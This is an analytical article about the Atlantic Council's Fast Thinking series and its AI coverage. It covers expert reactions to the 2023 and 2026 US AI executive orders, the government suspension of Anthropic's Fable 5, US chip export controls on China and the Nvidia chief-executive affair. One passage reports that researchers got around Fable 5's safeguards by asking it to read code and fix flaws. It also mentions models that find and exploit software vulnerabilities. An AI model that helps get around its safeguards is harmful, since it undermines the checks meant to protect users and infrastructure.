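# Fast Thinking, the Atlantic Council's rapid expert reaction series, and its coverage of AI

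## What Fast Thinking is and how much of it concerns AI

The Atlantic Council is a think tank in Washington, DC, that works on international affairs and the US role in them. In 2020 it described its commentary as expert and nonpartisan, covering topics from alliances and great-power competition to energy, the global economy and emerging technologies. Its staff and fellows belong to specialist centers, such as the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security and the Global China Hub, and five of its programs deal with technology. It also hosts public discussions, some on artificial intelligence (AI). For *Truth and trust in the AI supply chain* (2025), it invited specialists to its headquarters to discuss how to measure and govern the trustworthiness of the components of AI systems.

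Fast Thinking is the Atlantic Council's series on breaking news. A typical issue collects short comments from a handful of Council experts on one event, usually within a day or two, and goes out by email and on the website. On the series' home page, the editors promise "rapid insight and forward-looking analysis" whenever major global news breaks. Most of that news concerns wars, elections and trade. Of thirty issues the Council lists between September 2025 and November 2026, two carry the topic tag "Artificial Intelligence", and a third is about the chip company Nvidia.

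### How the series began and changed

The Atlantic Council published the first issue, *The US election's implications for allies and adversaries*, on 5 November 2020, two days after the presidential election and before anyone knew the winner. The editors welcomed readers to "our new service" and asked them to sign up for email alerts. Four experts commented, two of them "weighing in from" Washington, one from New York and one from Stockholm.

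The Atlantic Council published five issues of Fast Thinking in the series' first five days, on the election result, climate policy and the firing of the defense secretary. It listed ten more between 17 November and 2 December 2020, including three on 23 November, when Joe Biden was naming his cabinet. Since September 2025 an issue has appeared only about every two weeks, so a subject now has to be major, or close to the Council's usual concerns, to get one.

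In April 2021 the Council introduced two issues, one on a Russian-Chinese agreement about the moon and one on migration to the US border, with the words "On this episode of Fast Thinking". Each featured a pair of experts, and the word "episode" suggests a recorded conversation. Other issues from the same week, on sanctions against Russia and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, had the usual introduction, and "episode" does not appear in the 2026 listings.

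The Atlantic Council also changed the headlines. As late as January 2022, it began each one with the series name in capitals. By February 2023 it had dropped this prefix, except on an April 2026 issue about the Hungarian election. A reader who finds a recent issue through a search engine can therefore identify it only by the small label above the headline, and the Council publishes other pieces that look much the same.

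### The layout of an issue

The Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (15 May 2026) is a good example of the series. It opens with a paragraph headed "Get up to speed", which reports that President Trump had ended two days of talks in Beijing with President Xi Jinping, with no major agreement in sight on trade, technology or the war with Iran. It then lists the four experts behind "today's expert reaction", with their posts at the Council and, for two of them, earlier jobs in or around government.

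The comments follow as fifteen bullet points under four thematic headings: "The big picture", "Taiwan tightrope", "Chips, no dip" and "Trading places". Melanie Hart, who directs the Global China Hub, and Matthew Kroenig of the Scowcroft Center both appear in the first two parts, which lets the editors contrast their views. Hart thought Trump had made the United States look desperate for Beijing's favor. Kroenig thought the absence of a breakthrough was "a good thing", because the only breakthroughs he could imagine were impossible or undesirable. The chips part draws only on Kenton Thibaut of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, and the trade part only on the economist Josh Lipsky.

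Fast Thinking's editors quote and paraphrase what experts told them, add linking sentences of their own, and call the experts by first name throughout ("Matt argues", "Josh tells us"). Half of the thirty recent headlines are questions ("Is this the end of the Iran war?"), but the series is not in question-and-answer form, and no interviewer's questions appear in the May issue. The nearest thing to an interview is an early issue, from 23 November 2020, in which the editors turned to Dan Fried, a former ambassador, to answer "the big questions" about Antony Blinken, Biden's choice for secretary of state.

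The Atlantic Council's editorial staff write the linking text as "we", under the byline "By Atlantic Council". They introduced a March 2023 issue on Xi's visit to Moscow with "we reached out to our experts", and for an October 2026 issue on the Israeli election they wrote that they had "polled" them. The staff also do some reporting. One of the fifteen points in the May issue quotes no expert and instead relays a Chinese Foreign Ministry account of Xi's warning about Taiwan. Readers therefore cannot identify who chose the themes, ordered the voices and framed the event, although the opinions are attributed to named experts. There are exceptions, such as the issue of 12 January 2026 on a criminal investigation into the chair of the Federal Reserve, which the Atlantic Council credits to Lipsky alone.

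The May issue is dated the day the talks ended. The Atlantic Council also published same-day issues on the Trump–Xi meeting in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and the Hungarian election in April 2026. Other issues took a little longer. Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk region on a Tuesday in August 2024, and the Council published its experts' views that Thursday. At that speed, the experts are usually judging an announcement before anyone has acted on it. In the May issue, for example, Lipsky called a Chinese order for two hundred Boeing aircraft significant "if confirmed by China".

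On 24 August 2026 the Atlantic Council published the first edition of "Fast Foresight", a special edition of Fast Thinking in which experts try to anticipate news instead of reacting to it. Peter Engelke and Ginger Matchett, who work on forecasting at the Scowcroft Center, presented four scenarios about food, ranging from a narrow escape to political collapse. The scenarios combined two possible outcomes for each of two uncertainties: how soon oil and gas shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would return to normal, and whether a very strong El Niño would harm harvests in some regions or everywhere. AI appeared only in the reading list at the end, where the blurb for another Council publication mentioned a test of AI's forecasting ability.

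### Counting the AI issues

The Council tags its articles by topic. The rough count here includes every issue in the available listings tagged "Artificial Intelligence".

| Dates of the listed issues | Issues | With the AI tag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November – 2 December 2020 | 15 | 0 |
| 12 – 15 April 2021 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 September 2021 – 25 January 2022 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 February – 24 June 2023 | 10 | 0 |
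| 13 December 2023 – 8 December 2024 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 March – 25 June 2025 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 September 2025 – 12 January 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 February – 22 July 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 August – 19 November 2026 | 10 | 2 |

The last three rows cover the thirty recent issues. Two have the AI tag, *What did (and didn't) happen at the Trump-Xi summit*, of 25 September 2026, and the issue on the US midterm elections, of 4 November. The Nvidia issue followed on 12 November, after the exit of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but its tags are "East Asia" and "Technology & Innovation". AI's share is therefore one issue in fifteen by tag, or one in ten if the Nvidia issue is included. All three appeared within seven weeks, after twenty-three issues without the tag. Eleven of the thirty deal with the wars in Ukraine, Iran and Gaza or their diplomacy, and five with elections.

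Fast Thinking has covered technology since at least 2021. The Atlantic Council published an issue on China's hypersonic weapons that October and one on a possible digital dollar the following January. Each responded to a government decision or a rival's advance. The three recent issues follow the same pattern. They responded to a summit, an election and an alleged case of espionage, and none responded to the release of a new AI model.

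The count by tag understates how often AI comes up, because an issue can discuss AI without being tagged for it. The May 2026 summit issue has five tags on its own page, none of them for AI, yet Thibaut's part discusses the chips that China needs for its AI industry. The listings display only two tags per issue, but this is a smaller problem than it seems. The tags appear in alphabetical order, which puts "Artificial Intelligence" ahead of nearly all the others, and no listed issue has two tags that could have pushed it out of view.

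The midterms issue involves the opposite error. The Atlantic Council published *What the midterms will (and won't) change for US foreign policy* (2026) at about 5 p.m. Washington time on the day after the vote. Its headline and summary concern the shift of power in Washington and its effect on foreign policy as a whole, and neither mentions AI. The tag suggests that the editors counted AI among the policy areas the result might affect. But the site lists a reading time of four minutes, and a piece that short on all of foreign policy can include a few comments on AI at most, so it would be generous to count it as an AI issue in the same sense as one on Nvidia.

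The table also omits most of 2022, when the public release of ChatGPT brought AI to general attention, as well as the second half of 2023, the summer of 2025 and the weeks between 12 January and 20 February 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence* topic page partly fills the 2023 gap. It lists ten items from 18 August to 2 November 2023, including a report, a video and several press appearances, and none belongs to Fast Thinking. The summer 2025 gap matters more, because the White House released its AI Action Plan that July. Page breaks in the Council's archive suggest that about eight issues came out between late June and early September, and one of them may have dealt with the plan. The Council's own listings are also incomplete, since one version omits four issues from the second half of 2024 that another includes. It is safe to say that AI was rare in the series until September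 2026, but the listings are too incomplete to show that it was absent.

### AI under other labels

The low count understates the Council's coverage of AI, because much of its commentary on the subject ran elsewhere on the site, first in New Atlanticist and more recently in Dispatches.

New Atlanticist was the Council's main commentary blog. The Global Democracy Coalition's *New Atlantist* page (the Coalition's spelling) calls it the Council's flagship section and lists "lightning-fast expert reactions" among its contents. In April 2021 the Atlantic Council's *New Atlanticist* page listed Fast Thinking issues in the same stream as the blog's own articles, each under its own label, so Fast Thinking was both a named series and part of the blog.

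By November 2026, Dispatches had replaced New Atlanticist in the website's main menu, where it was listed next to Fast Thinking and described as "Reports from the front lines of global policy". Older articles keep the old label; the August 2026 reading list on food still labels a September 2025 article New Atlanticist. Judging from the menus and labels, Dispatches seems to have taken over the blog's role at some point between that article and the summer of 2026, though the Council may have run the two side by side for a time. Fast Thinking has continued separately under its own name.

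Three Atlantic Council pieces on AI ran under Dispatches rather than Fast Thinking. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), published in July, covers the suspension of a leading model from the American company Anthropic. In *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), published in September, several experts assess new commitments by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and the danger of AI to the human race. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), published on 2 October, argues that a new voluntary accord among AI companies would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The September piece has the substance of a Fast Thinking issue, with several experts responding to one fresh event. Length may partly explain the choice of label, since the site gives these pieces reading times of seven, nine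 and five minutes, against four for the midterms issue.

The Council has also covered presidential action on AI outside Fast Thinking. When President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the Council published its experts' comments that day, but it labelled the article New Atlanticist and began the headline with "Experts react". Its roundup on a 2026 order on AI is also not in the Fast Thinking archive.

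## Two AI executive orders, 2023 and 2026

The Council's two fullest roundups on AI each deal with an executive order, a directive from the president to federal agencies. Such an order has legal force without a vote in Congress, but it cannot replace legislation, and a later president can cancel it. The roundups ran outside Fast Thinking, but their experts had to judge the orders just as quickly. Enough has happened since then to compare those judgments with the results.

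### President Biden's order of October 2023

President Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills thirty-six pages in the Federal Register. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. He also invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets a president place demands on private companies, to make AI developers report their red-teaming results to the government. The order also covered labels for AI-generated content, discrimination, visas for AI specialists and the government's own use of AI.

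Most of the eleven experts in *Experts react*, the Council's roundup by Brookie, Whitman and colleagues, welcomed the order but worried about how it would work. Maia Hamin thought the red-teaming measures could lead to something like a testing regime for powerful models without waiting for Congress. Frances Burwell pointed out that the European Union was about to back similar aims with fines, while Biden relied on the government's influence in the market. Newton Campbell called the order aggressive but necessary, and expected court challenges and new burdens on developers.

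Steven Tiell was much harsher. He called the order "the equivalent of vaporware", meaning software that sounds good but never arrives, and complained that Biden had abandoned the emphasis on rights in his earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Tiell also wrote that the order made no mention of transparency, a doubtful claim, since Burwell and Carole House both counted transparency among its aims in the same article.

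Lloyd Whitman's forecast held up best. He wrote that much of the order's force would depend on rules and other measures that take time, face review in court and "can be revoked by a future administration". Trump revoked the order itself on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Lewis Brisbois, 2026), less than fifteen months after it was issued.

### What President Trump ordered in June 2026

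Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected organizations, under a program called Project Glasswing. Officials in Washington then debated how far to intervene. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The White House planned to issue a milder, voluntary order on 21 May, but withdrew it at the last minute amid opposition from technology executives.

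Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The signed order cut the government's maximum period of early access to a model from ninety days to thirty (some industry officials had wanted fourteen) and added the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

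The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is only three pages long. In it, Trump gave three bodies sixty days to set up a system for reviewing models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to devise classified tests of how well a model can hack and to set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models pass it and count as "covered frontier models".

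A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to thirty days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. All of this is optional, and under Section 3(c) nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

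Trump also gave the Treasury thirty days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would voluntarily coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones they find and decide which patches to distribute first. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

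### When the thirty days end

Ten experts commented on the order in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026). The editors' introduction misdescribes the order's central provision. Under the order, a window of up to thirty days ends when a model is released to trusted partners, but the introduction has it ending at public release and omits "up to". Ferren and Nguyen describe the window correctly in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), as does CSIS.

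The difference affects Raul Brens Jr.'s question. He noted that Washington had needed roughly two months to respond to Mythos, and asked whether thirty days would give slower institutions enough time to prepare. But the order gives those thirty days to the government. Most hospitals and utilities would have to prepare in the next stage, when trusted partners have the model and the public does not. Trump set no minimum length for that stage, so it could last for months, as it did with Mythos, or for a day. Brens's doubt therefore still holds, and it would have been stronger if he had mentioned that the May draft allowed ninety days, but none of the ten experts did.

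More time would not solve everything. Matthew Ferren, writing for CFR, considers finding flaws easier than patching them consistently, especially for school districts and water treatment plants, many of which still lack basic protections. In the Council's roundup, Safa Shahwan Edwards similarly wrote that many local organizations could not make full use of frontier models even if they had access, and that the order lacked investment in training. The text supports her point about training. Trump asked officials to look for existing grant money for developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and to expand the hiring of federal cybersecurity specialists, but neither measure trains staff at local organizations such as rural hospitals.

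### Voluntary review and the Fable 5 suspension

Kit Conklin welcomed the order most warmly. He compared it to the Federal Reserve's "dual mandate" to pursue both high employment and stable prices, since the government now had to protect the country's economic lead in AI while dealing with risks to national security. He thought a voluntary framework did this far better than licensing, which would slow American companies in their race with China.

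The comparison makes the order look stronger than it is. Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's mandate into law, whereas a future president can cancel Trump's order as easily as Trump canceled Biden's. Conklin also listed the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction among the risks, but the order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities.

Tess deBlanc-Knowles called the order "a promising step" that would clarify what the government expected of developers and give officials time to protect their own systems. But she said it depended on companies' goodwill, and she could easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process.

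The experts also disagreed about how much had changed. Nitansha Bansal thought the order could mark the government's shift from "AI innovation at all costs" to innovation with caution. She wrote that the administration seemed to accept that some of the risks could be reduced only by regulation. Will LaRivee thought the order arguably formalized what companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing.

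The evidence in June favored LaRivee. According to CSIS, five leading developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test their models before public release. Mehta and Williams concluded that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's approach. On the text alone, their reading is the better one, since section 3(c) disclaims the kind of regulation Bansal expected, but within ten days their reading looked much weaker.

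On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as the Atlantic Council recounted in its July article on the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same minor, already known vulnerabilities. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls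 on latest AI models*, an administration official instead blamed the company's unwillingness to address the problem.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

The voluntary framework did not exist until August, so the shutdown did not test it. The shutdown did show that the administration would not leave the release of models to the companies, although Conklin and CSIS had both supposed it would. Conklin had qualified his praise, writing that the order struck the right balance "at least for now". The shutdown also reversed deBlanc-Knowles's scenario. By its own account, Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch, but this cooperation did not prevent the shutdown.

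Two weeks after the suspension, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wider launch followed after officials approved it in July. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so the program is voluntary in name only. The center is a progressive think tank that plainly distrusts Trump, and Conner cannot show that fear motivated OpenAI. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" when he announced it, which suggests he was not enthusiastic about it.

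### Section 3(c) and the comparison with China

Conner also calls these actions a stark contradiction of section 3(c). Whether he is right depends on the clause's exact wording. In the Council's roundup, Matt Petit misquoted the clause as prohibiting agencies from "mandating pre-release code-audits, licensing, or permitting regimes". The quoted phrase does not appear in the order, which does not mention code audits.

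The actual clause is also weaker than a prohibition. It provides only that "this section" does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it doesn't affect agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used such a power against Fable 5. The suspension therefore probably didn't violate the order's text, though it went against its spirit.

Petit based part of his comparison with China on the misquotation. He wrote that China's internet regulator inspects a model's code, requires safety evaluations before release and checks for political alignment. He thought this made hostile exploits much less likely but created politically motivated blind spots. In his view, the United States remained exposed to sabotaged data and hidden backdoors because of the order's "prohibition against code audits". The order contains no such prohibition, and a company could agree to an audit under the voluntary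 framework. Petit also described the US government as "requiring" more oversight of covered models, although developers decide whether to submit them.

Petit's other argument, which does not depend on the quotation, is that Chinese officials push a model quickly into industry across the country once they approve it. The American order binds only the executive branch and relies on a small, largely elite group of trusted partners to spread the benefits, so Petit thought that matching China would take new local, state and federal laws. This puts him at odds with Conklin, who also judged the order by the race with Beijing but focused on how fast companies can build new models rather than how fast everyone else can put them to use. Light regulation may help companies build models, but it does little to help a town's water utility use them.

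### Secrecy and overlapping agencies

Both deBlanc-Knowles and Tiell objected to the classified benchmarks. DeBlanc-Knowles thought the government and industry would struggle to form shared expectations around criteria that officials cannot disclose. Tiell was more concerned about Congress, state governments and operators of hospitals and utilities, who would have to act on assessments they could not check. Vinh Nguyen, in the CFR analysis, was more hopeful, because early access would let the government see what frontier models can do, which only the companies that build them can see now. But he thought the definition of a covered model was the hardest part of the order to carry out, because a model that seems unremarkable on its own can become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software.

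The White House kept more secret than the critics had feared. Trump had ordered classification only for the benchmarking, but the White House withheld the whole voluntary framework. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, Semafor reported, and companies that had not been briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to join. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune on 4 August that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. LaRivee had hoped in June that the order might lead to common benchmarks with other countries, but that seems unlikely if those countries cannot read the benchmarks.

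The order also divided responsibility for testing. CAISI had led the government's testing of models for national security risks, including cyber risks. Trump set up a separate process for cyber capabilities, and deBlanc-Knowles warned that companies would not know which agency to work with on what. The late addition of the commerce secretary, who oversees NIST, gave CAISI's parent agency a consulting role but no power to decide.

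Fable 5 exposed the same confusion within the Commerce Department, which contains both CAISI, which had a testing agreement with Anthropic, and the export control office that shut down the company's models. In its July article, the Atlantic Council proposed that CAISI lead the evaluations and that the export office restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, though it conceded that CAISI was underfunded and had no confirmed director. It also wanted Congress to write public criteria for such restrictions into law, since executive measures are as easy to undo as to make. Whitman had given much the same warning about Biden's order.

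### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Sara Ann Brackett found the choice of the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse "puzzling". The government already had one in NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which had a historically high backlog. An inspector general had reported the week before on the database's insufficient funding and overlapping mandates, and CISA and NIST were already duplicating some of the work. Brackett wrote that a third agency would "add another cook to an already crowded kitchen" if it came without new money.

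Trump asked the clearinghouse to "deconflict" scanning, so the order's drafters had thought about duplication, which weakens her case. But the order also supports her case, because the officials whom the Treasury must consult include the heads of the NSA and CISA and nobody from NIST.

CSIS and CFR also questioned the Treasury's role and offered explanations missing from the Council's roundup. Mehta and Williams pointed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called in the country's leading financial executives when Mythos appeared. Ferren suspected that the Treasury was one of the few places that still had the capacity to do the job after deep cuts to the federal cybersecurity workforce.

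The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after Trump's deadline for forming it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. That is close to the confusion Brackett predicted. But she may have been too gloomy about Gold Eagle's usefulness. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts call the government's promises overblown but think the clearinghouse could help organizations decide what to patch first.

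### Attack, defense and what the order leaves out

Jen Roberts expected the order to hurt ransomware gangs in the short term, since they depend on victims who are slow to patch. Before each new model reaches the public, the NSA's tests would show how well it can attack computer systems. Roberts thought this would give the United States a longer-term advantage over its adversaries in both offensive and defensive operations.

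Her longer-term argument is plausible, although Trump presented the order as a defensive measure and restricted how the government can use its access. The size of the advantage depends on whether companies take part and how soon rivals catch up. Ferren notes that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight models, which anyone can download. He is also less confident about ransomware, because gangs may still find it cheaper to buy stolen credentials than to build attacks with AI.

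Tiell, the only expert to appear in both roundups, objected that Trump's order was "almost entirely security-focused". The text supports that description. After the opening statement of purpose, its substantive sections concern cyber defense, the review of models' hacking ability and the prosecution of computer crime. Tiell wanted rules for agencies' own use of AI, for example when health officials use it in clinical care or to decide who receives benefits.

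Biden's order set rules for the government's own use of AI, and Trump's has no equivalent. In 2023, Graham Brookie thought these rules stood out more than anything else in Biden's order. A defender of Trump's order could reply that a cybersecurity measure is the wrong place for them, but Biden's order covered both subjects.

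## Chips and China: the Trump-Xi summits and the Nvidia affair

Before the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June 2026, its AI controls mainly covered chips, and their main target was China. The three Fast Thinking issues closest to AI all concern China. Two cover meetings between Trump and Xi, and one covers the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive.

### Why the United States restricts AI chips

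Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of specialized processors. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and Chinese factories have struggled to match them. According to an explainer in Newsday, China's chip plants historically made only low-end processors for cars and appliances, though the government set out in 2014 to change that. A country that can't buy or make enough advanced chips has to train smaller models or wait longer for results. The US government can therefore slow a rival's progress in AI by requiring licenses for chip sales and refusing to grant them.

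The Biden administration introduced the main controls on chip exports to China in 2022, and Trump reinforced them before striking what Newsday calls a quid pro quo deal. Officials have at different times justified the controls on grounds of national security, human rights and economic competition. In 2025, the Trump administration began to require a license for the H20, the most powerful chip Nvidia could still sell to China. It cited the risk that the chip "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", Techstrong.it reported. Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it $5.5 billion in one quarter.

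Diversion occurs when a company outside China buys chips legally and then passes them on to a Chinese user. A data center elsewhere in Asia can also rent computing time to Chinese customers without shipping them any chips. Both routes make export controls hard to enforce, and diversion became central to the Nvidia affair.

### The Beijing summit in May

American investors had welcomed reports that the United States had approved about ten Chinese technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. In the 15 May issue of Fast Thinking, Kenton Thibaut doubted that the sales would go through, because Beijing wanted its AI industry to rely on Chinese chips, even "less capable" ones. She thought Chinese policymakers were prepared to accept short-term pain if it freed them from American pressure later.

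Huang had traveled to Beijing with Trump. Melanie Hart thought bringing so many business leaders made Washington look too eager to sign deals that weren't ready. She did not single out Huang, but his presence was awkward because his company wanted to sell China the goods that the controls restrict.

Thibaut also noted that Beijing had reportedly not raised the controls during the talks, a quick reading that specialist accounts support. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls had not been discussed. CSIS found this surprising, given Huang's last-minute addition to the trip and the public impasse over the H200. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) gives much the same explanation as Thibaut, that Beijing felt less urgency about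 the controls as it built up its own industry.

However, she said this was conditional, since Beijing tolerated the existing limits partly because it expected Washington to avoid "sudden, sweeping escalations" that could badly disrupt Chinese AI. Six months later, the Nvidia affair made such an escalation more likely.

None of the May issue's fifteen points mentions the AI dialogue with the United States that China announced as an outcome of the summit. MLex reported on 20 May that the two governments had agreed to resume talks on AI governance. The announcement may have come too late for an issue published the day the talks ended, and Washington had made no similar statement when CSIS wrote its analysis. Still, the issue mentions AI only as a reason China needs chips.

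### The Washington summit in September

By the summer, the risks of AI had become a diplomatic subject. Reuters reported plans for an AI dialogue on 21 July, and Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Trump hosted Xi on 24 September. Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with twenty-eight countries in July. A simpler explanation is that American officials had worried for months about what models such as Mythos could do.

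The Atlantic Council published *What did (and didn't) happen at the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) at about 2 p.m. Washington time the day after the summit. The editors promised to cover what the meeting had changed, what it had left unresolved and what to watch before the next one. The issue's AI tag probably reflects the change in the agenda more than any new editorial interest in AI.

The summit's results on AI were modest. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the leaders launched the AI dialogue and advanced new mechanisms for trade and investment, but left difficult questions open, including Taiwan and competition over technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), David Sacks, a fellow for Asia studies, wrote that the only clear winner was Zoo Atlanta, which is to receive two giant pandas,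 and that the leaders had made no headway in regulating AI.

These accounts are compatible, because a dialogue lets officials discuss AI without committing either government to a rule. The two sides had already agreed in May to resume such talks, so the launch was not entirely new. Any joint rules would have to reconcile the differences between American and Chinese regulation that Matt Petit described in June.

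### What was known when Huang resigned

On the morning of 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member after thirty-three years. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, noted that the company did not explain the resignation.

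Most observers looked to recent New York Times reports, which Franzen (2026) summarized that morning in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns*. The newspaper had reported that Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, an unrelated businesswoman who worked at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and that US intelligence believed she was a Chinese spy targeting him. It had also reported a relationship between Huang and a subordinate at Nvidia.

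Some of the claims were better supported than others. Nvidia had confirmed the resignation, and newspapers had reported the affairs. Intelligence officials believed the spying allegation, but China called it "purely unsubstantiated", according to Ng (2026), in *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?*. Even if the officials were right about Alice Huang, it wouldn't follow that Jensen Huang knew about the spying or gave her any secrets. His resignation didn't confirm the allegation either, because a relationship with a subordinate can be reason enough for a chief executive to leave.

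The Atlantic Council published its issue, *What Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit means for Washington, Wall Street, and Beijing* (2026), at 4:34 that afternoon, about six and a half hours after Franzen's article. Its reading time is six minutes, 50 percent longer than that of the September summit issue. The three questions in its headline are good ones, and specialists elsewhere were trying to answer them at the same time.

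### Early forecasts from outside the Council

The common forecast was that Washington would tighten controls. The Chinese experts in Zhang's article expected this, and so did many opponents of tighter controls. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, warned on the day of the resignation that sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. He preferred targeted enforcement. Rostoum (2026), in *The Nvidia Scandal Exposes American Blind Spots*, was more worried about gaps in existing efforts to keep advanced technology from China.

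In *Who are the winners and losers from the Jensen Huang affair*, published in the Straits Times on 14 November, Eyal (2026) wrote that Huang had lost his influence on chip policy and that advocates of a harder line on China were gaining ground. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also under pressure over claims that he had ignored export controls in the case of Megaspeed.

Franzen asked whether the departure might burst a possible "AI bubble", since so much American investment depended on confidence in Huang as a dealmaker. Castro wrote that investors had already lost hundreds of billions of dollars. The analysts in Ng's article thought that Chinese AI companies might face more pressure in the short term, but that the shock could also speed up Chinese chip development.

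### Huang's return

For several days the resignation looked final. Huang offered on 17 November to come back if invited, but Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, ruled this out on an earnings call. He said the directors had all agreed to let Huang go and had no plans to bring him back. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) also reported that the board had set up a standing committee on national security and export controls, with the company's compliance teams reporting directly to it. The next day Jones told employees that Huang had shown a "lack of candor", according to *The Fall and Resurrection of NVIDIA's CEO Jensen Huang* (Karat, 2026).

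Combs (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, reported that Trump, however, had already said bringing Huang back "isn't a bad idea". On 23 November, eleven days after resigning, Huang was chief executive again, and Smith, Detrow and Jarenwattananon (2026), in *Ex-White House AI advisor weighs in on national security*, asked a former Biden adviser what this meant for chip exports. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), a Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg, credits Trump's intervention with saving Huang's career.

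The Atlantic Council followed up on 24 November with *Huang is back at Nvidia* (2026), published under Dispatches rather than Fast Thinking. The full headline adds that "the fight over who controls chip exports is just beginning", and the summary mentions calls in Congress for a tougher crackdown.

Eyal's judgment that Huang had lost his influence was out of date nine days later. Because the president personally rescued him, Huang may have more access to the White House than before, though he also owes the president a favor. Franzen's bubble did not burst, and investors regained confidence when Huang returned, according to Global Times' *US politicians push stricter chip curbs on China amid Jensen Huang's return* (2026). Nvidia had also reported on 17 November that quarterly revenue was up 103 percent, but those sales came before the resignation, so they don't show how the company would do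 without him.

The forecast of tighter controls has held up best, although the affair doesn't fully explain them. The Commerce Department finalized a rule on AI exports within days of the resignation, too soon to have written it in response. By the end of November it had also restricted seven Asian companies, and federal investigators were examining whether someone had unlawfully rerouted chips, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026).

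The scandal has had its clearest effect in Congress. House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly twelve hours on 1 December. Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) reports that the chair of the House Intelligence Committee then asked him to testify at a classified hearing on 9 December. Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

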